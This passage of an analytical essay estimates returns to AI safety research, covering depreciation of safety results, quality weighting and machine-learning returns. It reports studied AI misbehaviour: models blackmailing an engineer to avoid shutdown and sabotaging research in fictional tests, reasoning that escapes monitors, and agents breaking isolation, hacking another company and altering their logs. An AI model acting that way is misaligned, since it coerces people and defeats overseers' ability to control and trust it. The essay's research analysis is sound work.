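If $30 million of outside spending instead counted towards everything, and the estimated benefit of the $100 million programme stayed the same, the next dollar for resilient foods would be about 45 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety on a logarithmic curve, down from the published 400. The 100-millionth dollar would be about 11 times as cost-effective, up from 6. So the footnote's choice accounts for most of the 400-fold advantage.

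The choice is reasonable if the early steps do not depend on the commercial work. Estimates for AI safety should likewise count outside effort only towards the tasks it helps. Mainstream research may have contributed a lot to getting models to follow ordinary instructions but very little to detecting a model that hides its intentions. An estimate of the returns to starting on the second task should not divide by all the effort spent on the first. For AI, the comparison instead uses one total for the whole safety community and leaves out mainstream machine learning.

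### Quality and relevance

Researchers also differ in productivity, which a count of researcher-years does not measure. At Norwegian universities, the most prolific fifth of tenured staff produced about half of all output, and the less prolific half produced about 15%. On average, someone in the top fifth therefore produced about 2.5 times the overall mean and someone in the bottom half about 0.3 times. This eightfold difference is nearly as large as the effect of adding 150,000 researcher-years from mainstream machine learning. Publication counts are a crude guide to the value of research, though, and a few important papers could make the true distribution even more uneven.

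Doubling everyone's productivity rating doesn't change the value of a newcomer's year, because the stock doubles along with the newcomer's contribution. Only the newcomer's productivity relative to the average matters. If that ratio is q and the stock is measured in years of average work, the newcomer's year is worth qb/(E + W). The career calculator sets q to 0.3 for a graduate's first two years, which cuts the value of those years by 70%.

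Quality weighting also changes estimates of how fast the field is growing. One estimate is that technical research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If 2,000 of them took full-time safety jobs, the 2025 headcount of 1,100 would almost triple. But if each counted as 0.3 of an existing worker, annual effort would rise by only about 55%. Someone who measured effort by headcount would overestimate its growth, and might blame diminishing returns when progress failed to keep up.

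The ratio of 0.3 may be too low for these fellows, since many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations also report a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise the fellows. A good supervisor might raise the output of several juniors, and counting only the supervisor's own papers would leave out this contribution.

For outside work, relevance probably matters more than ability. One set of models for comparing AI safety training programmes multiplies each year of research by three weights, for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic. The same approach could be used to estimate W from mainstream research. The conference data contain 23 other papers for every safety paper. If an average mainstream paper counts as 1% of a safety paper, outside work adds about a quarter to the stock. At 5% it more than doubles the stock, and at 50%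 it multiplies it by more than twelve. Nobody has measured this weight, and it surely differs between a paper on how networks store facts and one on faster image generation.

Recruiting a researcher from mainstream machine learning adds less to the stock of safety effort if their current work is already relevant to safety. An image-generation specialist whose work counts for almost nothing as safety effort adds nearly a full researcher-year by moving into safety for a year, while a robustness researcher whose work already counts at 60% adds only 0.4 researcher-years.

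## How far past safety research still applies when AI systems change

Research can also become less relevant over time, but the transfer argument counts old researcher-years in full. That is reasonable in mathematics, where proofs remain valid. A safety test or safeguard, however, may work only on the kind of system it was designed for, and developers keep replacing those systems.

### A stock that loses value

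Let S be the safety research that still applies, f the number of researcher-years that the field adds each year, and d the depreciation rate, the yearly share of past research that stops being useful. Then

yearly change in S = f − d × S

If f and d stay the same, S settles where the losses equal the gains, at f/d. With a depreciation rate of 30%, a field of 1,100 researchers, roughly the size of AI safety in 2025, would settle at about 3,700 useful researcher-years. The 30% is only an illustration. After t years, a piece of work keeps a share e^(−dt) of its original value, which is 74% after one year and 22% after five. (The first year's loss is 26% rather than 30% because the work loses value continuously, so the 30% applies to a shrinking amount.)

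Once the stock of research that still applies has leveled off, a field of constant size makes no further progress, because its new work only replaces work that no longer applies. To double the stock permanently, the field has to double the number of people working each year.

The stock that matters is the one that exists when dangerous AI arrives. On a logarithmic curve, a researcher-year from t years earlier is worth

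b e^(−dt)/S

Depreciation raises this value by making S smaller, so each addition to the stock is worth more, but it also lowers it because less of any early work remains useful. The table shows the net effect for a field that has done 6,300 researcher-years of work so far and stays at 1,100 people. It assumes that each doubling of the useful stock lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that with depreciation the stock has already settled at 3,700 researcher-years.

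| Years until dangerous AI arrives | Chance that one researcher-year today averts the catastrophe, no depreciation | The same chance, 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 5.1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million |

Depreciation therefore raises the value of today's work if dangerous AI is less than about three years away, and lowers it otherwise. It also gives people a reason to wait. Without depreciation, if the date dangerous AI will arrive is known, a year of work before then is worth the same whenever someone does it. With 30% depreciation and dangerous AI ten years away, a year of work just before it arrives is worth 20 times as much as a year of work today.

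If a funder instead creates a permanent post, the post eventually adds 1/d researcher-years to a stock of f/d, a proportional increase of 1/f, whatever the depreciation rate. Depreciation therefore matters a great deal for a single year of work, but hardly at all for a post that someone fills until AI arrives, as long as the stock has time to settle before then.

### Early arguments about timing

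Early writing on the timing of AI safety work is mostly about how to plan without knowing when dangerous AI will arrive. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

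At the time, the median expert in a survey that Ord cites expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. If the whole tenfold loss came from steady depreciation over 30 years, the rate would be about 8% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because some of Ord's reasons for the loss don't involve results that stop applying.

Ord recommended spending the early years on work that keeps its value, such as training people, raising money and choosing a better direction. An hour of early recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some work must be done in sequence, which is a reason to start some research early, but Ord was unsure how many years that work needs.

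Cotton-Barratt replied with the hedging argument that early work matters because AI might arrive before many people have worked on safety. His model includes short-sightedness explicitly. It compares work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"):

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

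Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives, and r is the total relevant work done by then. The median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on the "soon" case came out about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that case much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt warned that this result depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. On a square-root curve, the factor of 10 becomes 3.2 and the advantage disappears. The advantage also reverses in his second model, where work done now attracts more work later. In that model, work on the "later" case is about 1.5 times as valuable.

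The guesses about n imply very slow depreciation. If "soon" means in 10 years and "later" means in 45, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to depreciation of about 1.2% a year, and the highest guess, 3, to about 3%. At 30% a year the ratio would be about 36,000, so doing research now for the "later" case would be almost pointless.

Fast depreciation also weakens the hedging argument. In the earlier example, dangerous AI arrives when the stock is either 5,000 or 50,000 researcher-years, and a year of work now is worth eleven times as much as a later one. If the two possible arrival dates are five and fifteen years away and research depreciates at 30% a year, a year of work now is worth only about twice as much as one just before the later date.

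Cotton-Barratt later led a project to estimate these quantities, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, funded by a $119,670 grant from the Future of Life Institute. According to the grant summary, superintelligent systems will probably not have the same architectures as the AI of the time. The project planned to measure short-sightedness by looking at how people had expected to deal with past challenges before they arrived. Such a measurement would be a much better basis for a depreciation rate than colleagues' guesses.

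In 2022 two researchers built a more detailed model of how fast funders should spend money on AI safety. The model assumes that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research, and that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence over AI developers accumulate. Influence depreciates at 25% a year, because other companies may overtake the ones that listen. The researchers chose a rate of 3% a year for research. They had guessed that between 1% and 30% of the work on current language models would still be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived only in 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022, that guess implies depreciation of 4–16% a year, but they calculated the rate over 38 years.

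They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending was at most 3%. One reviewer who had worked on simpler models of the same question thought the approach was largely right but found mistakes serious enough to make the numbers unreliable.

| Basis for the rate | Depreciation per year | Share of value left after 5 years | Share left after 15 years |
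|---|---|---|---|
| Median guess in Cotton-Barratt's model | 1.2% | 94% | 84% |
| Rate chosen in the 2022 spending model | 3% | 86% | 64% |
| Guess about language-model research in the same model | 4–16% | 44–81% | 8–52% |
| Ord's tenfold loss, spread over 30 years | 8% | 68% | 32% |
| Illustration | 30% | 22% | 1% |

All of these rates are guesses. They make little difference if dangerous AI is a year or two away, but over 15 years they change the value of today's work by a factor of up to about 75.

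### Results that stop applying and problems that get harder

Safety can fall behind even if all past research still applies, because the problem itself may become harder as AI becomes more capable. To separate the two effects, let D be the difficulty of the problem and write the benefit as

a + b ln(S/D)

Losing half of the past research that still applies (halving S) reduces the benefit by b ln 2, as does the problem becoming twice as hard (doubling D). But the next researcher-year is worth b/S, so its value doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second. The difference also affects timing, because early work loses value when results stop applying but still counts in full if the problem only gets harder.

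Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is mainly about alignment getting harder. He is so positive about current models that he would probably choose the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human if he had to pick. His worry about future models could be justified even if the methods that aligned current models still work.

Greater capability can also make old methods obsolete. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads this text may still recognise dangerous plans as well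 as before, but it misses any plan that the model doesn't write down.

### What survived the change to language models

Some early research concerned how to give a machine human values. Cotton-Barratt called this the value-loading problem and listed it among the tasks to work on in case AI arrived soon. A central difficulty then was describing those values precisely enough for a computer. Language models made this part much easier because they learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. Anthropic now describes the character it wants Claude to have in a long, plain-English document it calls a constitution.

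The other part of the problem, getting a system to act on the values it can describe, remains. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. In their experiments, models that knew the document better also blackmailed less often in a fictional test, which suggests they had absorbed some of it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Early researchers' distinction between knowing values and having them is therefore still useful, while attempts to write those values in a formal language have lost much of their purpose.

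Researchers did much of the early interpretability work on networks that recognise images, then turned to transformers, the design behind today's language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the aims that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021. They wanted to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does. They hoped this might help people anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist, which depended on the research losing its usefulness only slowly as AI systems changed.

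Both of the best-known company teams have since moved away from full reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and Smith (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team would instead try to solve practical safety problems directly and measure its progress by experiment. The team had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's report of negative results from using them on practical tasks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

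This is only partly evidence of depreciation. DeepMind's team gave up on sparse autoencoders because they performed poorly, and a method can perform poorly even if the systems it examines haven't changed. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with changing systems, since they include the growing unreliability of written reasoning and the need to explain recent incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

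Researchers have also put some older ideas to new uses. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress information and then reconstruct it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. This method takes the idea of learning by reconstruction from earlier tools, but it needs a network that can write.

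The next architecture change could make more of this work obsolete. The interpretability company Goodfire recently found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of transformer raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is one of several signs that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. testingthewaters expects at least some of these findings to transfer to other models, perhaps until fully recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their own state back into themselves, become the norm.

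### Whether safety training generalises

The shift from chatbots to agents is the clearest recent example of safety work that stopped being sufficient. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents that use software tools. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attributed this to a gap in the safety training, rather than to another part of the training encouraging blackmail.

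They then tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4 with different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
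| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last set of examples was the least like the test, yet it matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on a broader set of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

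This suggests that some kinds of safety work lose their value much faster than others. A fix that trains away one failure may stop helping as soon as people use the model differently, while teaching a model why some actions are wrong may still help. Narrow fixes also make the stock of useful research look larger than it is, because they remove the failures a test can detect but not the tendency behind them.

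The method for finding good training data may stay useful longer than the data itself. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution before they trained a model on it. Skipping this rewriting step raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. A future developer could repeat the step with a better model and a different constitution.

However, these experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how well the methods will work on more capable ones. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different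 values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. A training method that works today may therefore have different effects after a developer changes an earlier stage of training.

### Agriculture also has to replace old research

Research depreciates in mature fields as well as in AI safety. Pests and diseases evolve to attack crops that once resisted them, so some agricultural research only prevents yields from falling. *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?* (Sparger, Norton and colleagues, 2013) estimated that about 40% of US agricultural research is maintenance of this kind. An earlier version of the study, *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* (Sparger, Heisey and colleagues), found that the share of maintenance in research on particular commodities rose from about 35% in 1986 to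 41% in 2008.

Recent evidence on wheat points to a similar proportion. A study of 849 varieties in Argentina, France, the UK and the US found that yields improved by about 73 kilograms per hectare each year, but only about half of this came from higher genetic potential. *Half of Wheat's Yield Gains May Be Maintenance, Not Progress* (2026) explains why it is misleading to measure progress by growing old and new varieties side by side. The old ones do worse partly because threats have evolved since their release. Comparing an old AI safeguard with a new one could mislead in the same way. If attackers have learned to defeat the old safeguard, the new one may look like a large advance when it only restores the earlier level of protection.

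We can turn the share of maintenance into a rough depreciation rate. If effort grows steadily at rate g, the useful stock is f/(g + d), and replacing what it loses takes a share of each year's effort equal to

d/(g + d)

Bloom and colleagues' data show corn research growing by about 4–8% a year. At that rate, a 40% maintenance share implies depreciation of about 3–5% a year, which is similar to the slower guesses for AI safety and far below 30%. If AI safety results depreciated by 30% a year while effort grew by 21% a year, about 61% of the work would go into replacing old results.

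The formula also shows why the records of mature fields can't settle how quickly research depreciates. When effort grows steadily, the useful stock is proportional to effort whether depreciation is 0% or 30%, so Bloom and colleagues' data would show the same relationship between effort and output in either case. The depreciation rate makes a visible difference only when growth in effort slows. A field with fast depreciation then soon stops improving, while one with slow depreciation can keep improving for decades.

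Ignoring maintenance may make research look less valuable than it is. Sparger and colleagues point out that the benefits of agricultural research include preventing losses. A year of level yields may look like a year without progress, even if yields would have fallen without the research. AI safety may have similar years, in which misbehaviour stays level while models become much more capable.

### Skills, institutions and concepts

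The usual reply to worries about depreciation is that a researcher-year, besides producing a result, trains the researcher, strengthens an organisation and sometimes gives the field a concept that others can use. Another version of the 2022 spending model separates "things that grow", such as skills, knowledge and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date, such as adding safety features to current systems. Direct work depreciates at 50% a year in that version, so the best plan under those assumptions is to hold most of the field's capacity in reserve until AI is close. If the median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2040 or later, that means using no more than about 3% of capacity each year on direct work.

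A single depreciation rate can't represent this mixture. Suppose a fifth of the value of each year's work is in skills and concepts that depreciate at 5% a year, and the rest is in results that depreciate at 50%.

| Age of the work | Value left, single rate of 30% | Value left, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 22% |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 15 years | 1% | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.2% | 7% |

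The two are indistinguishable after five years, but after fifteen the mixture has kept more than eight times as much value. Under the mixture, the useful stock of a field with 1,100 researchers would settle at about 6,200 researcher-years instead of 3,700, and skills and concepts would make up about 70% of it. The next researcher-year would be worth 40% less if AI arrived immediately, but about five times as much if it arrived in fifteen years.

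This reply doesn't show that people should stop doing research and concentrate on recruitment. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that doing research attracts people who want to do it, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had also acknowledged that some early research helps a field gain academic credibility and learn which problems deserve attention. On these views, a project on an obsolete model may have been worthwhile even if nobody uses its findings.

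Skills and institutions can lose value too. People leave, organisations close, and human research skills may matter less if AI systems do most of the research just before the deadline. An organisation may also keep working on an old approach because its staff know it best. But the interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic each took only about a year to switch from a long-standing agenda to problems that current models had made more urgent, which is somewhat encouraging.

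## What the records of machine learning and AI safety show

Machine learning is a much closer comparison for AI safety than corn or semiconductors. Safety researchers use the same tools and publish at the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers, and new models overtake both groups' results. Several groups have tried to measure returns to machine-learning research, mostly to find out whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. The same estimates also show how much progress a doubling of effort has brought in machine learning.

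### The law of motion

Most of the estimates use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, I is the research effort in a given year, and θ sets the overall pace. The other two parameters describe how returns diminish:

- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a technology that is twice as advanced grows half as fast with the same effort.
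- λ measures how much faster progress is when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Studies of whole economies, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects, put it anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. When technology and effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, which came to 5.1 for chips and 0.18 to 0.33 for corn. If r is 1, doubling the effort eventually doubles A.

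The equation has a logarithm built into it. If λ is 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is

ln(A) = ln(1 + βθE) / β

where E is the effort accumulated since the start. This has the same form as the curve for Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems, which is nearly straight at first and logarithmic once E is large. Anyone who fits the law of motion has already assumed that returns become logarithmic when progress is measured in doublings of A. The data then determine only how steep the curve is. Estimates of r are therefore no evidence that returns in machine learning are logarithmic rather than, say, saturating.

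### Estimates for software and machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu tested whether machine-learning models were getting harder to find in the earliest study, his 2020 master's thesis. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes how he measured effort by the number of different authors who published on a topic, and progress by standard benchmarks, 56 of them in computer vision. The number of authors in computer vision grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in older fields.

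Later studies mostly measure software efficiency, which rises when a program needs less computation to perform equally well. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how much each new version improves. They had 255 observations of its progress from 2013 to 2024 and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, which means that doubling effort multiplies efficiency by about 5.3. Fitting the full law of motion gives an r of 0.83, so doubling effort multiplies efficiency by only about 1.8.

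For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a long period. With a single observation, the estimate of r depends partly on what the estimator believed beforehand. They started with a very vague belief, a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used a similar method, measured effort by the number of published papers, and also covered language models.

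| Software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles, 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |

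The ranges assume that the law of motion is right and that the counts of authors or papers track the relevant effort. Residual connections, an important technique in language models, came from computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed them. If the omitted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on spending and staff at OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT. Its spending on compute (computing power) grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold. They assumed that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. In continuous growth rates,

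r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is half the estimate they got by counting papers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also arrive at about 1, by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they review run from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold for the whole development process. If effort triples each year, these imply an r of 0.4 and 2.1.

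The estimates may also be biased in either direction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, nevertheless uses 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues, though it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in a related parameter.

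### One more researcher without more computers

If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, as in the OpenAI calculation, hiring 1% more people without buying more computers raises effort by only about a third of 1%. The usual calculators for AI safety careers treat 1% more people as 1% more effort, so they would overstate the value of another researcher threefold for research that needs as much compute as OpenAI's. The error would be small for theory or governance, which need few computers, and larger for work that involves training and testing big models.

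The correction depends on how well people can make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

### What machine-learning returns would imply for safety

In the earlier example, cutting the expected number of catastrophic failures from eight to one took less than one doubling of effort with returns like those in chips, and about 17 doublings with returns like those in corn breeding. With an r of 1, it takes three. Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for the three branches of machine learning together run from 0.4 to 3.2, so the same cut could take about eight doublings at the low end of r or about one at the high end.

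This range is narrower than the one from chips and corn, but safety could still be either an easy problem or a very hard one within it. Applying the range to safety also assumes that safety improves with effort the way efficiency does. Developers can measure efficiency within hours, and they profit from every improvement. A developer who tries to make a model less likely to deceive people may not be able to tell whether the change worked.

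### What a returns curve for AI safety would need

Estimating a returns curve for AI safety directly would require yearly data on the effort spent on a problem, a measure of progress on the same problem, and enough change in both to tell one curve from another.

There is almost no data on how research effort in AI safety has changed over time. The published headcounts cover the field as a whole, use different definitions of who belongs in it and leave out most work done outside it. Cunningham and colleagues face a similar shortage of data on AI companies, and ask the companies to publish their staff numbers by seniority and role and their compute spending by research area. Measuring safety effort would require the same figures for each safety problem, because the number of people working on governance has little to do with a fall in blackmail by AI agents.

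The measure of progress also has to capture something other than general capability, which rules out many popular safety benchmarks. Three other measures look more promising.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models tended to be somewhat easier to trick into giving forbidden answers, so resistance to misuse prompts is not a by-product of capability. This resistance is hard to measure consistently from year to year because developers train their models against known attacks. An old list of attacks becomes too easy, and scores on a new list can't be compared with earlier ones.

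Whether returns diminish also depends on how risk is measured. Suppose safeguards cut the success rate of a typical attack from 10% to 1%, and later to 0.1%, with each cut taking one doubling of effort. For an attacker who tries once, the first cut lowers the chance of success by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9, so returns diminish steeply. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once before the cuts. The first cut lowers that chance by 37 points and the second by 54, so returns increase.

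**Misbehaviour in audits.** Misbehaviour has clearly fallen, both in Anthropic's automated audits and in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, where extra training cut it from 22% to about 1%. That 22-fold fall doesn't give a credible estimate of r, because a small team was targeting a particular failure and the growth of the whole field is the wrong measure of its effort. Crediting the fall to a year in which the field grew by 21%, and dividing the growth rates, would give an r of 16, three times the figure for chips. The test also has little room left to show progress, since a rate of 1% can fall by only one more percentage point.

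Evidence from outside such tests is less encouraging. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. We can't estimate how often this happens from a single incident, and these were a different company's models. But the incident shows how serious misbehaviour can occur in new scenarios even as scores on known ones fall. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, so auditors may miss more than they used to.

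Interpretability researchers have made progress by describing a model's internal states in words, but this cannot be measured in the same unit as earlier results because the leading company teams have moved from full reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. The number of network components that researchers can explain and the number of hidden motives they find in an audit are different measures, so a curve drawn through both would partly reflect the change in goals.

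### Why four doublings are too few

Even a perfect count of effort and a consistent measure of progress might not be enough to determine the shape of the curve. The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, or just over four doublings. The table shows how a logarithmic curve and a square-root curve would divide the same total progress over four doublings of effort.

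| Doublings of effort | Progress so far, logarithmic | Progress so far, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 61% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The curves are never more than 17 percentage points apart, and an analyst who doesn't know the exact starting and finishing levels can bring them even closer. If the true curve is a square root, the best-fitting logarithm misses the five data points by at most 9 percentage points.

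If each of the five measurements has a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, an analyst who chooses the curve that fits better will choose the wrong one about one time in five. With errors of 20 points, the analyst will be wrong about one time in three. If the field had grown through ten doublings, with one measurement at each and errors of 10 points, the analyst would be wrong about one time in 70.

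Semiconductor research also doubled little more than four times in Bloom and colleagues' data. Researchers can still tell that a logarithm fits chip progress better than a square root does because they can count transistors almost exactly, but no measure of AI safety is nearly as precise.

Measuring more often would help if the errors were independent, but a flawed test tends to be wrong in the same direction every year. More data also help less when effort and progress rise together. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 years of data on US productivity and research effort, which had a correlation of 0.974. For estimating β and λ separately, those 67 years provided only about as much information as three uncorrelated observations. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

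After four doublings, the next researcher is worth about 1.8 times as much on the square-root curve as on the logarithmic one. Over the next four doublings, the square-root curve predicts four times as much progress as the logarithmic curve.

### Counting quality-adjusted research years

Without a returns curve, people who fund training programmes and workshops often measure the research effort those programmes produce. Some models use quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which weight each year of research by the type of researcher, their ability and their topic. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten of a research scientist's, and a PhD student's or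 engineer's as a tenth of one, before further adjustments, including one for the chance of leaving the profession.

In one example, a funder pays $500,000 for a scientist to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden flaws planted in a model. The estimate rests on the assumptions that the scientist is ten times as able as average, that the topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and that the scientist would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. Multiplying gives 100 QARYs, or 84 after small reductions for timing and productivity, which is about 170 per $1 million. Funding an equally able PhD student for five years gives an estimated 35 QARYs per $1 million. Much of the gap comes from counting a student's year as a tenth of a scientist's.

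Results across all the programmes range from 4.7 QARYs per $1 million for a high-school fellowship to 29,000 for a social event at a machine-learning conference. A gap that large may remain even if people disagree a lot about the weights. Funders can also use such figures to find out which assumptions drive a decision. The modellers describe most of the inputs as first guesses and say the results should support decisions rather than determine them.

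One of the most important guesses in the models is how the value of research changes over time. The models discount research by 20% per year, so a year of work now is worth about six years of work eight years from now, when today's undergraduates might be finishing their PhDs. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value a year of work now at only about a quarter of a year of work then. The relative value of research done eight years from now differs by a factor of about 26 between these two assumptions.

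A QARY is a unit of effort, so it belongs on the horizontal axis of the returns curve. Converting QARYs into a lower chance of catastrophe still requires an estimate of what each doubling achieves. Discounting future QARYs by 20% and then dividing by the larger future stock would also penalise later work twice for much of the same crowding. The models' discount rests partly on the argument that early work is more valuable because fewer people are doing it, and on a logarithmic curve, growth of 21% a year already lowers the value of a researcher-year by about 17% a year.

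### Asking experts and running experiments

The other common substitute is to ask people who know the field. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Managers of safety teams could answer the same questions. The questions describe changes they can picture, and the answers would show whether they think their progress is limited by researchers or by compute.

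Such answers would still be opinions, and people are not very good at judging their own productivity. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic estimated a gain of about four times from a newer model. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret. Experts may likewise be more reliable about which safety problems need more people than about how much a doubling would reduce the risk.

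An experiment could answer the narrower question better than historical data can. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. A funder could do the same with safety grants, randomly assigning larger and smaller budgets to similar teams working on one problem and scoring the results on tests the teams hadn't seen. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of historical data, in which effort and progress rise together for many reasons.

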